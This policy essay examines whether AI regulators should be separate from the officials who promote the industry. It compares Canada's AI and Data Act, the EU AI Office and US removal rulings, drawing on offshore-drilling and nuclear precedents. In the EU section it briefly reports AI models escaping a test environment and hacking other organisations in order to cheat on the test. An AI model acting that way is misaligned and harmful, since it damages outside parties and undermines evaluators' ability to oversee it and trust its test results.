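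In his order, Burgum says that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations rather than the structure of the MMS. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had already objected when Interior announced its plans for the merger. In *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, it pointed out that an independent commission had found dangerous conflicts of interest in having one agency handle both leasing and safety. Both could be true, because companies can cause a blowout that a better regulator would have prevented. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated offshore regulation after the disaster have also warned that the merger could weaken oversight.

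In August the acting head of the merged agency announced that he was leaving for Halliburton, an oilfield services company (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton had cemented the well that blew out under the Deepwater Horizon. Splitting or merging agencies does not address this kind of move, which needs its own rule on what officials may do after they leave.

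### Do regulators with two jobs do worse?

Carrigan also studied agencies other than the famous failures. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme, partly on whether it met its goals. He combined the grades for meeting goals into a score for each of 144 agencies.

| What the agency does | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
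| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies with mixed jobs scored about nine points lower than the other agencies as a group, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017). The gap stayed about the same size when Carrigan controlled for funding and political leaning, and when he compared agencies within the same department.

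This supports the usual view that mixing jobs is a bad idea, but not the usual explanation that promotion crowds out safety. If it did, these agencies should have done badly at regulation and better at everything else, but they did about equally badly at both, scoring 49.0 and 48.2. Staff at the mixed agencies were a little less likely to say they understood how their work related to the agency's goals, but this explained only part of the gap.

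Carrigan attributes the rest to coordination. An agency with conflicting jobs can separate the staff who do them, as the MMS did with royalties, but it then loses much of the benefit of having them in one organisation. Splitting the agency has the same drawback. In his view, a combined agency can still be better than two separate ones if the jobs depend heavily on each other, even though combined agencies do worse on average. This also helps explain why governments keep dividing such agencies and putting them back together.

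His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they had to take conflicting attitudes towards the people they dealt with. This is the more relevant finding for AI, since South Korea's science ministry has to help OpenAI find a site for a data centre and may also have to fine the company.

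The scores have serious limits as evidence about safety. Carrigan counted an agency as mixed if it had even one programme that wasn't regulatory, such as a research grant, so most of his mixed agencies may not have promoted the industries they regulated. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. The budget office also gave noticeably higher grades to agencies with a conservative reputation. Carrigan corrected for this, but it suggests the graders were not neutral. An agency could also score well by meeting a target for issuing permits quickly, even if it missed a dangerous fault.

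### What the accidents can't tell us

The AEC, NISA and the MMS are well known because people were unhappy with them, and two presided over disasters. As Carrigan points out, memorable failures like these can make a pattern seem more common than it is. To find out whether mixed mandates cause accidents, one would also need to count the mixed regulators that never had an accident and the single-purpose regulators that did, such as the NRC with Three Mile Island.

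Comparing a country before and after a split doesn't isolate the effect of the split, because governments usually change several things at once. After Deepwater Horizon, the United States also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers and increased inspections. Japan kept most of its reactors shut for years after Fukushima and wrote stricter safety standards. The United States has had no serious nuclear accident since 1979, a record that many experts credit to rigorous regulation, according to ProPublica. But the separation of 1975, the lessons of Three Mile Island and luck could all have contributed, and major accidents are too rare to determine how much each mattered.

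A useful comparison would follow similar regulators over the same years, some with a promotion mandate and some without. It would measure something that happens often, such as how long companies take to fix a fault after an inspector finds it. Even this comparison could mislead, because a government that separates regulation from promotion may already care more about safety.

One argument for separation, which doesn't depend on accident rates, is that it makes it easier for outsiders to see when safety is traded for growth. When one agency has both jobs, an official can make that trade without telling anyone, and outsiders may never learn that there was a choice. When the jobs belong to separate agencies, the promoter has to ask the regulator to give way. In 2025 this pressure became public through a published order, a dismissal that made the news and a meeting that three people described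 to reporters.

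## Canada's AI and Data Act: a commissioner under the industry minister

In June 2022 Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, under which the same minister would court investors and enforce the rules. The US Congress had done the opposite for nuclear power in 1974, when it took safety away from the agency that promoted the industry. The Canadian act was part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. It never became law, but the government rewrote it in 2023 after critics complained about the conflict between the minister's two roles. The two versions therefore show how much independence an enforcer can gain while staying in the minister's department.

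The minister was François-Philippe Champagne, who ran the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Its mandate includes improving conditions for investment and increasing Canada's share of world trade, as Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) point out in *Planned Obsolescence*, a report from CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. The department also wrote the bill. An official from its innovation policy branch told MPs that his team had drafted it to meet objectives ministers had set (openparliament.ca).

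### What the minister could do under the 2022 bill

The bill mostly covered "high-impact" AI systems, which the Cabinet would define later. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* lists the minister's powers. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the rules, the minister could order it to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, and then to fix any problems the audit found. If a system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it. The minister could also demand records and publish details of a breach.

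Section 33 let the minister name a senior official of the department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, "whose role is to assist the Minister", according to the text in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023). The minister could delegate any power to the commissioner except the power to make regulations, but did not have to delegate anything or even appoint a commissioner. The section gave the commissioner no fixed term or protection against removal.

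The bill provided for two kinds of financial penalty. The Cabinet could set up a scheme of administrative fines, which would not need a court, and either decide who would run it or let the minister decide. Breaking the main rules was also an offence, for which a court could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

Public prosecutors, from the service whose director had refused SNC-Lavalin a settlement in 2018, would decide whether to take an offence to court. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, published in March 2023, stressed that the minister could refer cases to them but would have no say in what they did next. This protection was real but came late in the process. The minister controlled the audits that would produce much of the evidence, and prosecutors might never hear about a breach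 that nobody referred to them.

The bill also created a few crimes that were more serious, such as recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and did. Police could investigate those without the minister's involvement.

### What the 2023 amendments changed

On 28 November 2023, Champagne gave the House of Commons industry committee the text of his proposed amendments, according to Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023). In the accompanying guide, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) acknowledged complaints that the minister would have a conflict of interest between enforcement and economic development.

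The amendments gave the commissioner the powers of investigation. The commissioner could audit a company on reasonable grounds, enter its premises, copy its data and test its models. The commissioner would also publish an annual report on enforcement.

Under a new section 15.1, the minister could ask the commissioner to audit a company. The commissioner had to agree if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and otherwise had to refuse and give the minister written reasons.

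This would have stopped a minister from using an audit to harass a company that had done nothing suspicious. But it would also have made it legal for a minister to direct the commissioner towards particular companies under suspicion. No enforcer can follow up every suspicion, so a minister who requested audits only of foreign companies could have kept the commissioner too busy to look at Canadian ones. The section did not require anyone to publish the requests.

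Under the amended text, the minister kept the power to order a company to fix a breach, and the power to shut down a system became broader. The minister could also order a company to withdraw a system if there was no way to make the company comply. The provisions on administrative fines did not change.

The commissioner would still have worked in the industry department, and the minister would have chosen the commissioner. If the post was vacant, the minister would have exercised the commissioner's powers. In principle, a minister who disliked an assertive commissioner could therefore have kept the post empty once that person left, and taken over the audits.

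### The critics and their alternatives

Christelle Tessono and five co-authors warned in 2022 that the commissioner lacked independence. The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, and a research centre at McGill University built on their work in *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023). In a discussion they had held with more than 30 people from universities, campaign groups and industry, the lack of independence was called "the most glaring travesty" of the bill. The two organisations argued that a commissioner whose powers came from a minister with two competing roles might serve the minister's interests and avoid criticising policy.

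Liauw and Krishnamurthy compared the AI commissioner with the Privacy Commissioner, who would have enforced another part of the same bill. The Privacy Commissioner is independent and reports directly to Parliament. A separate tribunal would have imposed the fines under the privacy part. According to the Library of Parliament, the tribunal's members would have served for up to five years, and the government could have removed them only for cause. The government chose not to give AI enforcement similar protection from ministers.

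The critics suggested three ways to make the commissioner more independent.

The Dais and the McGill centre preferred to make the commissioner an officer of Parliament. The government would have to consult all party leaders about the appointment, and one or both houses would have to approve it. The commissioner would then answer to Parliament, as the Auditor General does. This option offers the most protection from an industry minister, who could not choose or threaten to replace the commissioner. However, the commissioner would need a well-funded office with its own technical experts.

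If Cabinet appointed the commissioner, the minister would recommend someone after an open selection process and Cabinet would approve the choice. Canada appoints its Competition Commissioner this way. A witness from the Dais told the committee that this was imperfect but would put some rules around the appointment, according to openparliament.ca. The minister would still have a large say in who got the job, so the commissioner's independence would depend heavily on whether the law made the commissioner hard to dismiss. The bill's rules for the privacy tribunal were one possible model, though they allowed the government to reappoint members, which it cannot do with the Director of Public Prosecutions.

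The Privacy Commissioner's office already had staff, expertise and independence, which supported giving it the job of enforcing the Act. One witness also saw a case against this, because the risks of AI go beyond privacy. For example, a hospital system that sends the wrong patients home could kill people without misusing anyone's data.

A witness from Meta also thought that the commissioner should report to Parliament, but for a different reason. She told the committee that the bill would let the commissioner audit companies and access their users' data remotely, a power she called "unprecedented in liberal democracies", according to openparliament.ca. Meta had reason to worry about what a government might do with that data, while the Dais worried that a minister would protect companies. An independent commissioner would help with both problems but would still have the power Meta objected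 to.

### The government's reasons

The companion document argued that AI was changing so quickly that early enforcement decisions would significantly affect policy. The people enforcing the rules would therefore have to work closely with the people writing them, under the minister's direction. The commissioner would start by educating companies and take on enforcement gradually. The document also said that setting out the commissioner's role in statute would separate it from the department's other work.

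This argument has some merit. When a law is new and its terms are vague, the first few cases do much to settle its meaning, and officials who have seen those cases will write better regulations. But the minister could have learned from the cases without deciding them. An independent commissioner could publish reasons for each decision, and the minister could respond by changing the rules for everyone. The government also justified the arrangement by the needs of the "early years", yet section 33 set no date for making the commissioner independent.

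In his letter to the committee, Champagne urged MPs to pass the bill both to protect Canadians and because uncertainty about regulation would make Canada less attractive to investors. Clear rules can attract investment, so a minister has a good reason to write them, but a much weaker reason to enforce them against a company that is already investing.

### A breach by a company the minister subsidises

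Suppose the industry department has promised a Canadian company C$100 million towards a computing centre. The company also sells software that ranks job applicants, and one applicant sends the commissioner evidence that nobody checked the software for bias. The table shows who would make each decision. The last column assumes that an independent commissioner would take over all the minister's enforcement powers, as CIPPIC wanted.

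| Decision | 2022 bill | With the 2023 amendments | Independent commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing the commissioner | Minister | Minister | Parliament or Cabinet |
| Starting an audit | Minister, unless delegated | Commissioner | Commissioner |
| Ordering the company to fix or withdraw the software | Minister, unless delegated | Minister | Commissioner |
| Imposing an administrative fine | Whoever the Cabinet chose | Whoever the Cabinet chose | Commissioner or a tribunal |
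| Prosecuting | Public prosecutors | Public prosecutors | Public prosecutors |

Under the 2022 bill, the applicant's letter might not lead to any action. The bill had no formal procedure for complaints, as the Dais and the McGill centre noted, and the minister could decline to order an audit. If the minister had delegated that power, the commissioner could order one, but would be investigating a company that the minister, the commissioner's boss, was paying.

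The amendments would have let the commissioner test the software without asking the minister and conclude that the company had broken the law. The company would get a copy of the audit report, and the minister would then decide how to respond. An order to withdraw the software might ruin the company and waste the public money promised to it. The minister could take no action without explaining why, although the amendments required the commissioner to give written reasons for refusing an audit. The annual report might mention the case, but probably only after the software had ranked many more applicants.

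An independent commissioner could order the company to fix the software. The minister could still write to the commissioner about the jobs at stake, as Shawcross would have allowed, and could decide separately whether to keep paying the subsidy. The commissioner might give the company more time after reading the letter, but the commissioner, who had not promised the company any money, would make the decision and be responsible for it.

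### What Canada has proposed since

Bill C-27 died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, according to DLA Piper (2026). Canada has since created the post of Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, held by Evan Solomon, who has no department of his own. Under the Government of Canada's 2025 *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage*, those two departments must support him. He therefore relies partly on the Department of Industry, which would have housed the AI commissioner.

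Solomon clearly has a mandate to promote AI. In a July 2026 interview with Nichols (2026, *Q&A*), he explained why the government wants Canadians to adopt it. In September he told an AI conference in Montreal that Canada would have a technology regulator "with teeth" and hinted at an upcoming decision about an AI supercomputer (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). A few days later he said he had talked to other G7 governments about setting up an AI safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

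The regulator is the Digital Safety Commission, whose mandate is to prevent online harm. Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June 2026, would add data protection to that mandate and rename the body the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, according to DLA Piper. The bill is mainly about privacy. It has provisions on automated decisions but does not replace the AI and Data Act, according to Gowling WLG. It might apply to a company that ranks job applicants by computer, but it contains no general safety regime for powerful AI models. In August 2026 the Parliament of Canada still listed the bill at first reading.

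Under Bill C-36, the renamed commission would issue binding orders and impose penalties, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* (2026). The maximum administrative fine would be C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The bill drops the separate tribunal that C-27 would have created for privacy cases (Gowling WLG, *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*, 2026).

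A commission is further removed from the minister than a departmental official is, though its independence depends on who appoints its members and how easily the government can remove them. For privacy, however, the bill moves away from the model that critics had wanted for AI, because it takes enforcement of private-sector privacy law away from the Privacy Commissioner, an officer of Parliament. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator*, objects to this change and calls the commission overloaded because it would handle both privacy and online harm. If he is right, companies could escape scrutiny because the commission was too busy, even if no minister intervened on their behalf.

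## The European Union: the Commission as promoter and enforcer

Canada's proposed commission would at least sit outside the minister's department. In the European Union, the officials who enforce the rules on the most powerful AI models work in the same department as officials who promote AI. They form the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission also proposes laws, funds research and industrial projects, and negotiates trade with the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, lead the Commission under a president, Ursula von der Leyen.

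Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. National authorities enforce the rules on most other AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

### A department with two jobs

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the department that handles digital policy, according to the encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. A chart of the Office's tasks from artificialintelligenceact.eu (2024) says it must help other departments promote the use of AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the Office's new lead scientific adviser, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, will work on "innovation and adoption" as well as on testing models.

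The politician in charge is Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. Tech sovereignty is a policy of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described the policy as a strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. In the last week of July 2026, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros and announced record investment in AI infrastructure.

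While the Act was under negotiation, Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) proposed a more separate enforcer, an AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs Push for New Office to Enforce the EU’s AI Rulebook*. Conservative MEPs had resisted earlier ideas for an AI agency because of the cost.

The Office, as enacted, is barely separate from the Commission. The Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office means the Commission, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*. Under *Article 88*, the Commission has exclusive power over the providers of general-purpose models. It must entrust this work to the Office but may organise itself as it likes.

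The AI Office's staff can investigate a company and draft a decision, but the Commission imposes the fine (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The commissioners normally take important decisions together, though they can empower one commissioner to act for them. Deciding together makes it harder for a single commissioner to protect a favourite company, but it also means that a fine on an American AI company could come before the commissioner who is negotiating tariffs with Washington.

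### Powers and staff since August 2026

The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three, which it would normally use in this order:

- It can demand information, such as technical documentation and summaries of the data a company used to train its model.
- If that is not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint experts to do so. The company must give access, including to source code.
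- If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm, such as help with making a biological weapon or a loss of human control. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for refusing information or access is 1% or €7.5 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion.

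Before August, the Commission relied on developers' goodwill for access to models. OpenAI gave it access to a new model in the spring, while Anthropic was slower to provide access to Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed officials. A Commission spokesman said that once the Office's powers began, it would ensure access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

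According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to formal powers if they fail. These talks are quick and suit a field in which companies know more than officials do. But outsiders can't tell whether a dialogue ended because the company fixed a fault or because the Office gave up.

The Act also allows a kind of settlement. If a company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The commitments must concern the risk, so an unrelated promise of investment would not qualify.

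Virkkunen told an MEP in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people by one count (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later the Commission announced 38 more staff, according to McNeil. The organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

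The EU AI Office will find it hard to hire technical staff. It has advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Recruits must be EU citizens, and some applicants took other jobs while their applications took months to process. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, employed about 250 people in August 2025.

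### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

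Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview. She said the Commission had not sent them to every provider because it had recently been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). That is a sensible reason, but the politician who gave it also wants AI investment. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders could not check which companies had not received a formal request.

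By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked other organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In July two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

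It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The answer will affect every developer, so the question is partly one of policy, but the Commission has to answer it while investigating two named companies. As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine under the Act.

### Independence for national authorities only

The AI Act has stricter independence rules for national authorities. *Article 70*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the Act, requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments must also give them enough money and skilled staff, and review this every year. But the article neither requires an authority to be outside a ministry nor protects its head from dismissal.

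*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) points out that no equivalent requirement applies to the Commission when it enforces digital law. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but this doesn't protect a case from the influence of the Commission's own plans for trade and industry.

Governments have applied Article 70 in different ways. Spain created a new AI supervision agency in 2023 and attached it to the ministry in charge of digital policy. In 2024 Poland's digital ministry drafted a law for a new Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, whose name covers both promotion and enforcement. Some other countries gave the job to their data protection authorities, which EU law already required to be independent. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the deadline for naming a national contact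 point was August 2025, but the European Commission's list had only eight of the 27 by March 2026.

The data protection authorities' record suggests that a legal duty of independence does not guarantee vigorous enforcement. Italy's authority issued an emergency order against ChatGPT in 2023. Ireland's authority, the lead regulator for most of the large American platforms, dismissed 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision, according to a finding that Zenner and Koomen quote. That figure comes from a campaign group that files such complaints, and the Irish authority's critics also blame a lack of resources. Still, in 2024 the German authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each.

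### What the 2026 amendments moved to Brussels

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in its official journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, but it also gave the AI Office more to enforce.

According to a summary from the European Parliament, the Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model. ChatGPT is an example. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. It has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority in these cases.

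National authorities keep oversight of some AI systems even when one company made both the system and the model. According to RGPD's *Article 75*, these include AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, and systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, also lists AI for the administration of justice.

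Centralising these cases lets the people who test a model also examine the chatbot built on it, and it saves companies from dealing with 27 readings of the same rule. But it also moves the cases from authorities that must act independently to a body with no such duty.

During the negotiations, governments also argued about how much discretion the Office should have. One draft obliged it to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion. The next allowed it to investigate but did not require it to, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. Discretion lets a small office concentrate on serious cases, but a duty to open proceedings would have made inconvenient cases harder to ignore, because refusing to act would have broken the law.

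The rules of procedure for the Office's new cases were still in draft in November. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft's provisions on access to the file but asked for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

### Pressure to be lenient and pressure to be harsh

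AI Act enforcement is too new to provide much evidence of political influence, so most of the evidence comes from other EU laws. The Digital Services Act covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act is meant to stop the largest platforms from shutting out competitors. The Commission enforces both against the biggest companies, most of which are American.

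The United States openly asked for concessions on digital regulation in return for relief from its steel tariffs, according to *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper from Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, called this blackmail. In August 2025 President Trump threatened sanctions against the EU officials who enforced the Digital Services Act, according to Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025). An independent agency might do little about threats against individual officials, because sanctions could also restrict its own officials' banking and travel.

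The Commission has given way to trade threats before. It suspended work on a digital tax in 2021 and dropped a sovereignty requirement for cloud services in 2024, both after American pressure. These were policy decisions, though, and politicians are entitled to make such bargains.

The reports about particular companies are more worrying. In 2025 the Commission hesitated over its Digital Markets Act decisions against Apple and Meta while Trump was threatening tariffs. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026), which links to a report in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, says that in early 2026 von der Leyen personally ordered the delay of a fine on Google that the competition department had already prepared. If that is right, the head of the Commission intervened in a specific case. More than 30 campaign groups called the delay a surrender.

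But the Commission did find Apple and Meta in breach in 2025, and it fined Google in July 2026. Trump responded to the Google fine by threatening substantial tariffs (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Delay can still do harm, because a company may keep profiting from the conduct in the meantime and learn that it is worth asking Washington for help.

Others want the Commission to be tougher on foreign companies, sometimes for industrial reasons. A 2024 paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, urged the EU to coordinate enforcement against giant non-European firms "for strategic objectives", one of which was to clear space for European start-ups. The EU should enforce the law when those firms break it, but someone who chooses cases to help European companies has little reason to investigate a European company for the same conduct.

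Bruegel warns that the Commission might penalise foreign firms unfairly in the mistaken belief that this would make Europe less dependent on their technology. It takes this danger as seriously as the danger of leniency. Vague terms such as "systemic risk" leave room for unfair penalties. Zenner and Koomen add that the Commission has reasons to spare national champions when it needs their governments' votes on a law or the EU budget.

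Bruegel also concedes that nobody has yet shown that the Commission applied any of the three laws incorrectly. The Commission had made only a few decisions by March 2026, and the courts had not reviewed them. Cases it never opened would be even harder to find. The argument for an independent enforcer therefore depends more on the Commission's motives, and on press reports about a few delays, than on a record of wrong decisions.

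### What the Commission may delegate

The EU cannot simply hand the Commission's powers to an independent regulator. Under *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the Commission may delegate clearly defined executive powers to an outside body, such as an EU agency, but not discretion wide enough to amount to making policy. The rule protects democratic accountability by keeping policy decisions with the institutions that answer for them.

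The court relaxed the limit in 2014, when it allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises credit rating agencies among others, some discretion over short selling (betting that a share price will fall). It did so because the law set objective criteria and courts could review ESMA's decisions. In 2024 the EU went further by setting up the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will directly supervise 40 large financial groups and can fine them.

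Both agencies have protections that the AI Office lacks. The table compares them with the Digital Enforcement Agency that Zenner and Koomen propose, drawing on their paper and Bruegel's.

| | AI Office | ESMA | AMLA | Proposed agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes a fine | The Commission | ESMA | A chair and five full-time board members | A similar board |
| Who appoints the leader | The Commission | ESMA's supervisory board, with Parliament's approval | The Commission, Parliament and national governments | National governments, from a Commission shortlist that Parliament approves |
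| Grounds for early removal | The AI Act sets none | Serious misconduct or unfitness | Serious misconduct or unfitness | Serious misconduct or unfitness |
| Fees from supervised companies | None from model providers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies can challenge decisions in the EU courts under all four arrangements. ESMA's leaders serve five-year terms, renewable once, and Zenner and Koomen would copy this. The prospect of a second term would give the chair a reason to please the Commission. Canada avoided this problem by giving its Director of Public Prosecutions a single term.

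Under *Meroni*, whether an agency could enforce a given part of the AI Act depends on the type of decision involved. Requesting documents, testing models and checking compliance are technical tasks. Deciding which models pose a systemic risk is closer to policy, so Zenner and Koomen would leave it with the Commission.

The hardest task to classify is judging whether a company has done enough about a systemic risk. Bruegel argues that the AI Act mostly regulates products and leaves the enforcer little discretion, but it also accepts in the same paper that assessing a company's safeguards is complex and may be subjective. The second description seems more accurate for a risk such as loss of control, because nobody yet knows how much protection is enough. An agency's first rulings on such a risk could therefore come close to making policy.

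### Bruegel against Zenner and Koomen

In March 2026 Bruegel recommended an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act. It thought the Digital Services Act needed one most because arguments about free speech had put that law under the most political pressure, in both Europe and the United States. The law's obligations were also unlikely to change soon.

AI law, by contrast, was still changing. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and national governments hurriedly added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Three years later, before the Act was fully in force, the Commission proposed to amend it. Bruegel worried that an agency would take away the people who best understood the rules, just when the Commission needed them to write better ones. It also noted that a separate agency may lose its influence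 over new laws, which can matter more than any single case.

Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, and Koomen, a technology policy analyst, published their plan in September. They want it to cover the AI Act. In the short term, existing regulators would meet in a forum to coordinate their work. During the next budget period, from 2028 to 2034, the EU would turn an existing body that manages health and digital funding into the Digital Enforcement Agency. The agency would investigate and fine the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose models. In the long term, the EU would change its treaties to allow fully independent enforcers.

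They answer Bruegel mainly by arguing that the relevant parts of the AI Act would have been in force for about two years by the time the agency started work. This is only a partial answer, since AI could change a great deal by 2028 and lawmakers could amend the Act again. If the rules must be stable before an AI enforcer can be independent, independence may take a very long time.

The people who write the rules also don't need to control enforcement to learn from it. As with Canada's AI bill, they could read an independent enforcer's published decisions. Zenner and Koomen have the better argument on this point, and their plan would leave policy with the Commission.

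Bruegel's worry about expertise is more serious, because there are so few experts to divide. Zenner and Koomen think their agency would need 450 to 500 people, including about 140 for general-purpose models and data. They expect roughly 350 to come from the Commission, but this figure includes planned posts as well as filled ones. If the planned posts stay empty, the new agency will inherit few staff, and the Commission will lose the few specialists it has.

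Reusing an existing body also saves less effort than it seems to. The funding body cannot use enforcement powers against companies, so the EU would have to pass a new founding law and amend several others. Even AMLA, which had strong political support, expected to take about four years to become fully operational.

Events since March have weakened one of Bruegel's reasons for treating the two laws differently. When Bruegel wrote, the Commission could not yet impose fines under the rules for general-purpose models. By October it was investigating two of America's most important AI companies. A threat of tariffs would now be as natural a response to an AI case as to one about online speech. Bruegel's main argument for independence is that it makes such threats less worthwhile. That argument resembles the High Court's in the BAE case, and it now applies to AI as well.

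A milder remedy would keep enforcement in the Commission but separate the staff. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, suggested dedicated teams for the Commission's conflicting roles. This could begin soon and would make it easier to keep investigators away from colleagues who are courting the same company. But the commissioners would still take the final decision, and the president, not the staff, reportedly delayed the Google fine. CERRE's members include several companies that a new agency would supervise, though CERRE has since proposed such an agency itself.

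Some supporters of an agency would partly link it to industrial policy. Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, argues that a stronger EU body would also help Europe secure its technological sovereignty. An enforcer with that aim would have its own promotion mandate.

### The reviews of 2028 and 2029

The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 112*. A year later, the Commission must report on the structure of enforcement and on whether the EU needs an agency to fix any shortcomings, according to Springlex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*.

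The Commission will therefore judge whether to give up some of its own power. CERRE warns that the Commission can be biased when it evaluates its own legislation, and the same risk applies here. The reviews will also arrive after the EU's seven-year budget begins in 2028, so Zenner and Koomen want governments to settle the plan for an agency while they negotiate that budget.

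## The United States: AI enforcement under presidential control

The EU could give the AI Act an independent enforcer if its governments wanted one, but the US Congress has lost most of its power to create one. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason, and its reasoning would cover almost any federal agency that enforced AI rules. No such agency exists yet, but the government's treatment of Anthropic has already shown that it can punish an AI company without one.

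### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law that created the agency let the president remove them only for cause. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he did not accuse them of misconduct and told them only that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to get her job back.

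She relied on a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, which also began when a president dismissed an FTC commissioner without giving a cause. The Court ruled against the president because it thought the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court and involved no executive power. Dozens of agencies now have similar protections, including the nuclear regulator whose commissioner Trump dismissed in 2025.

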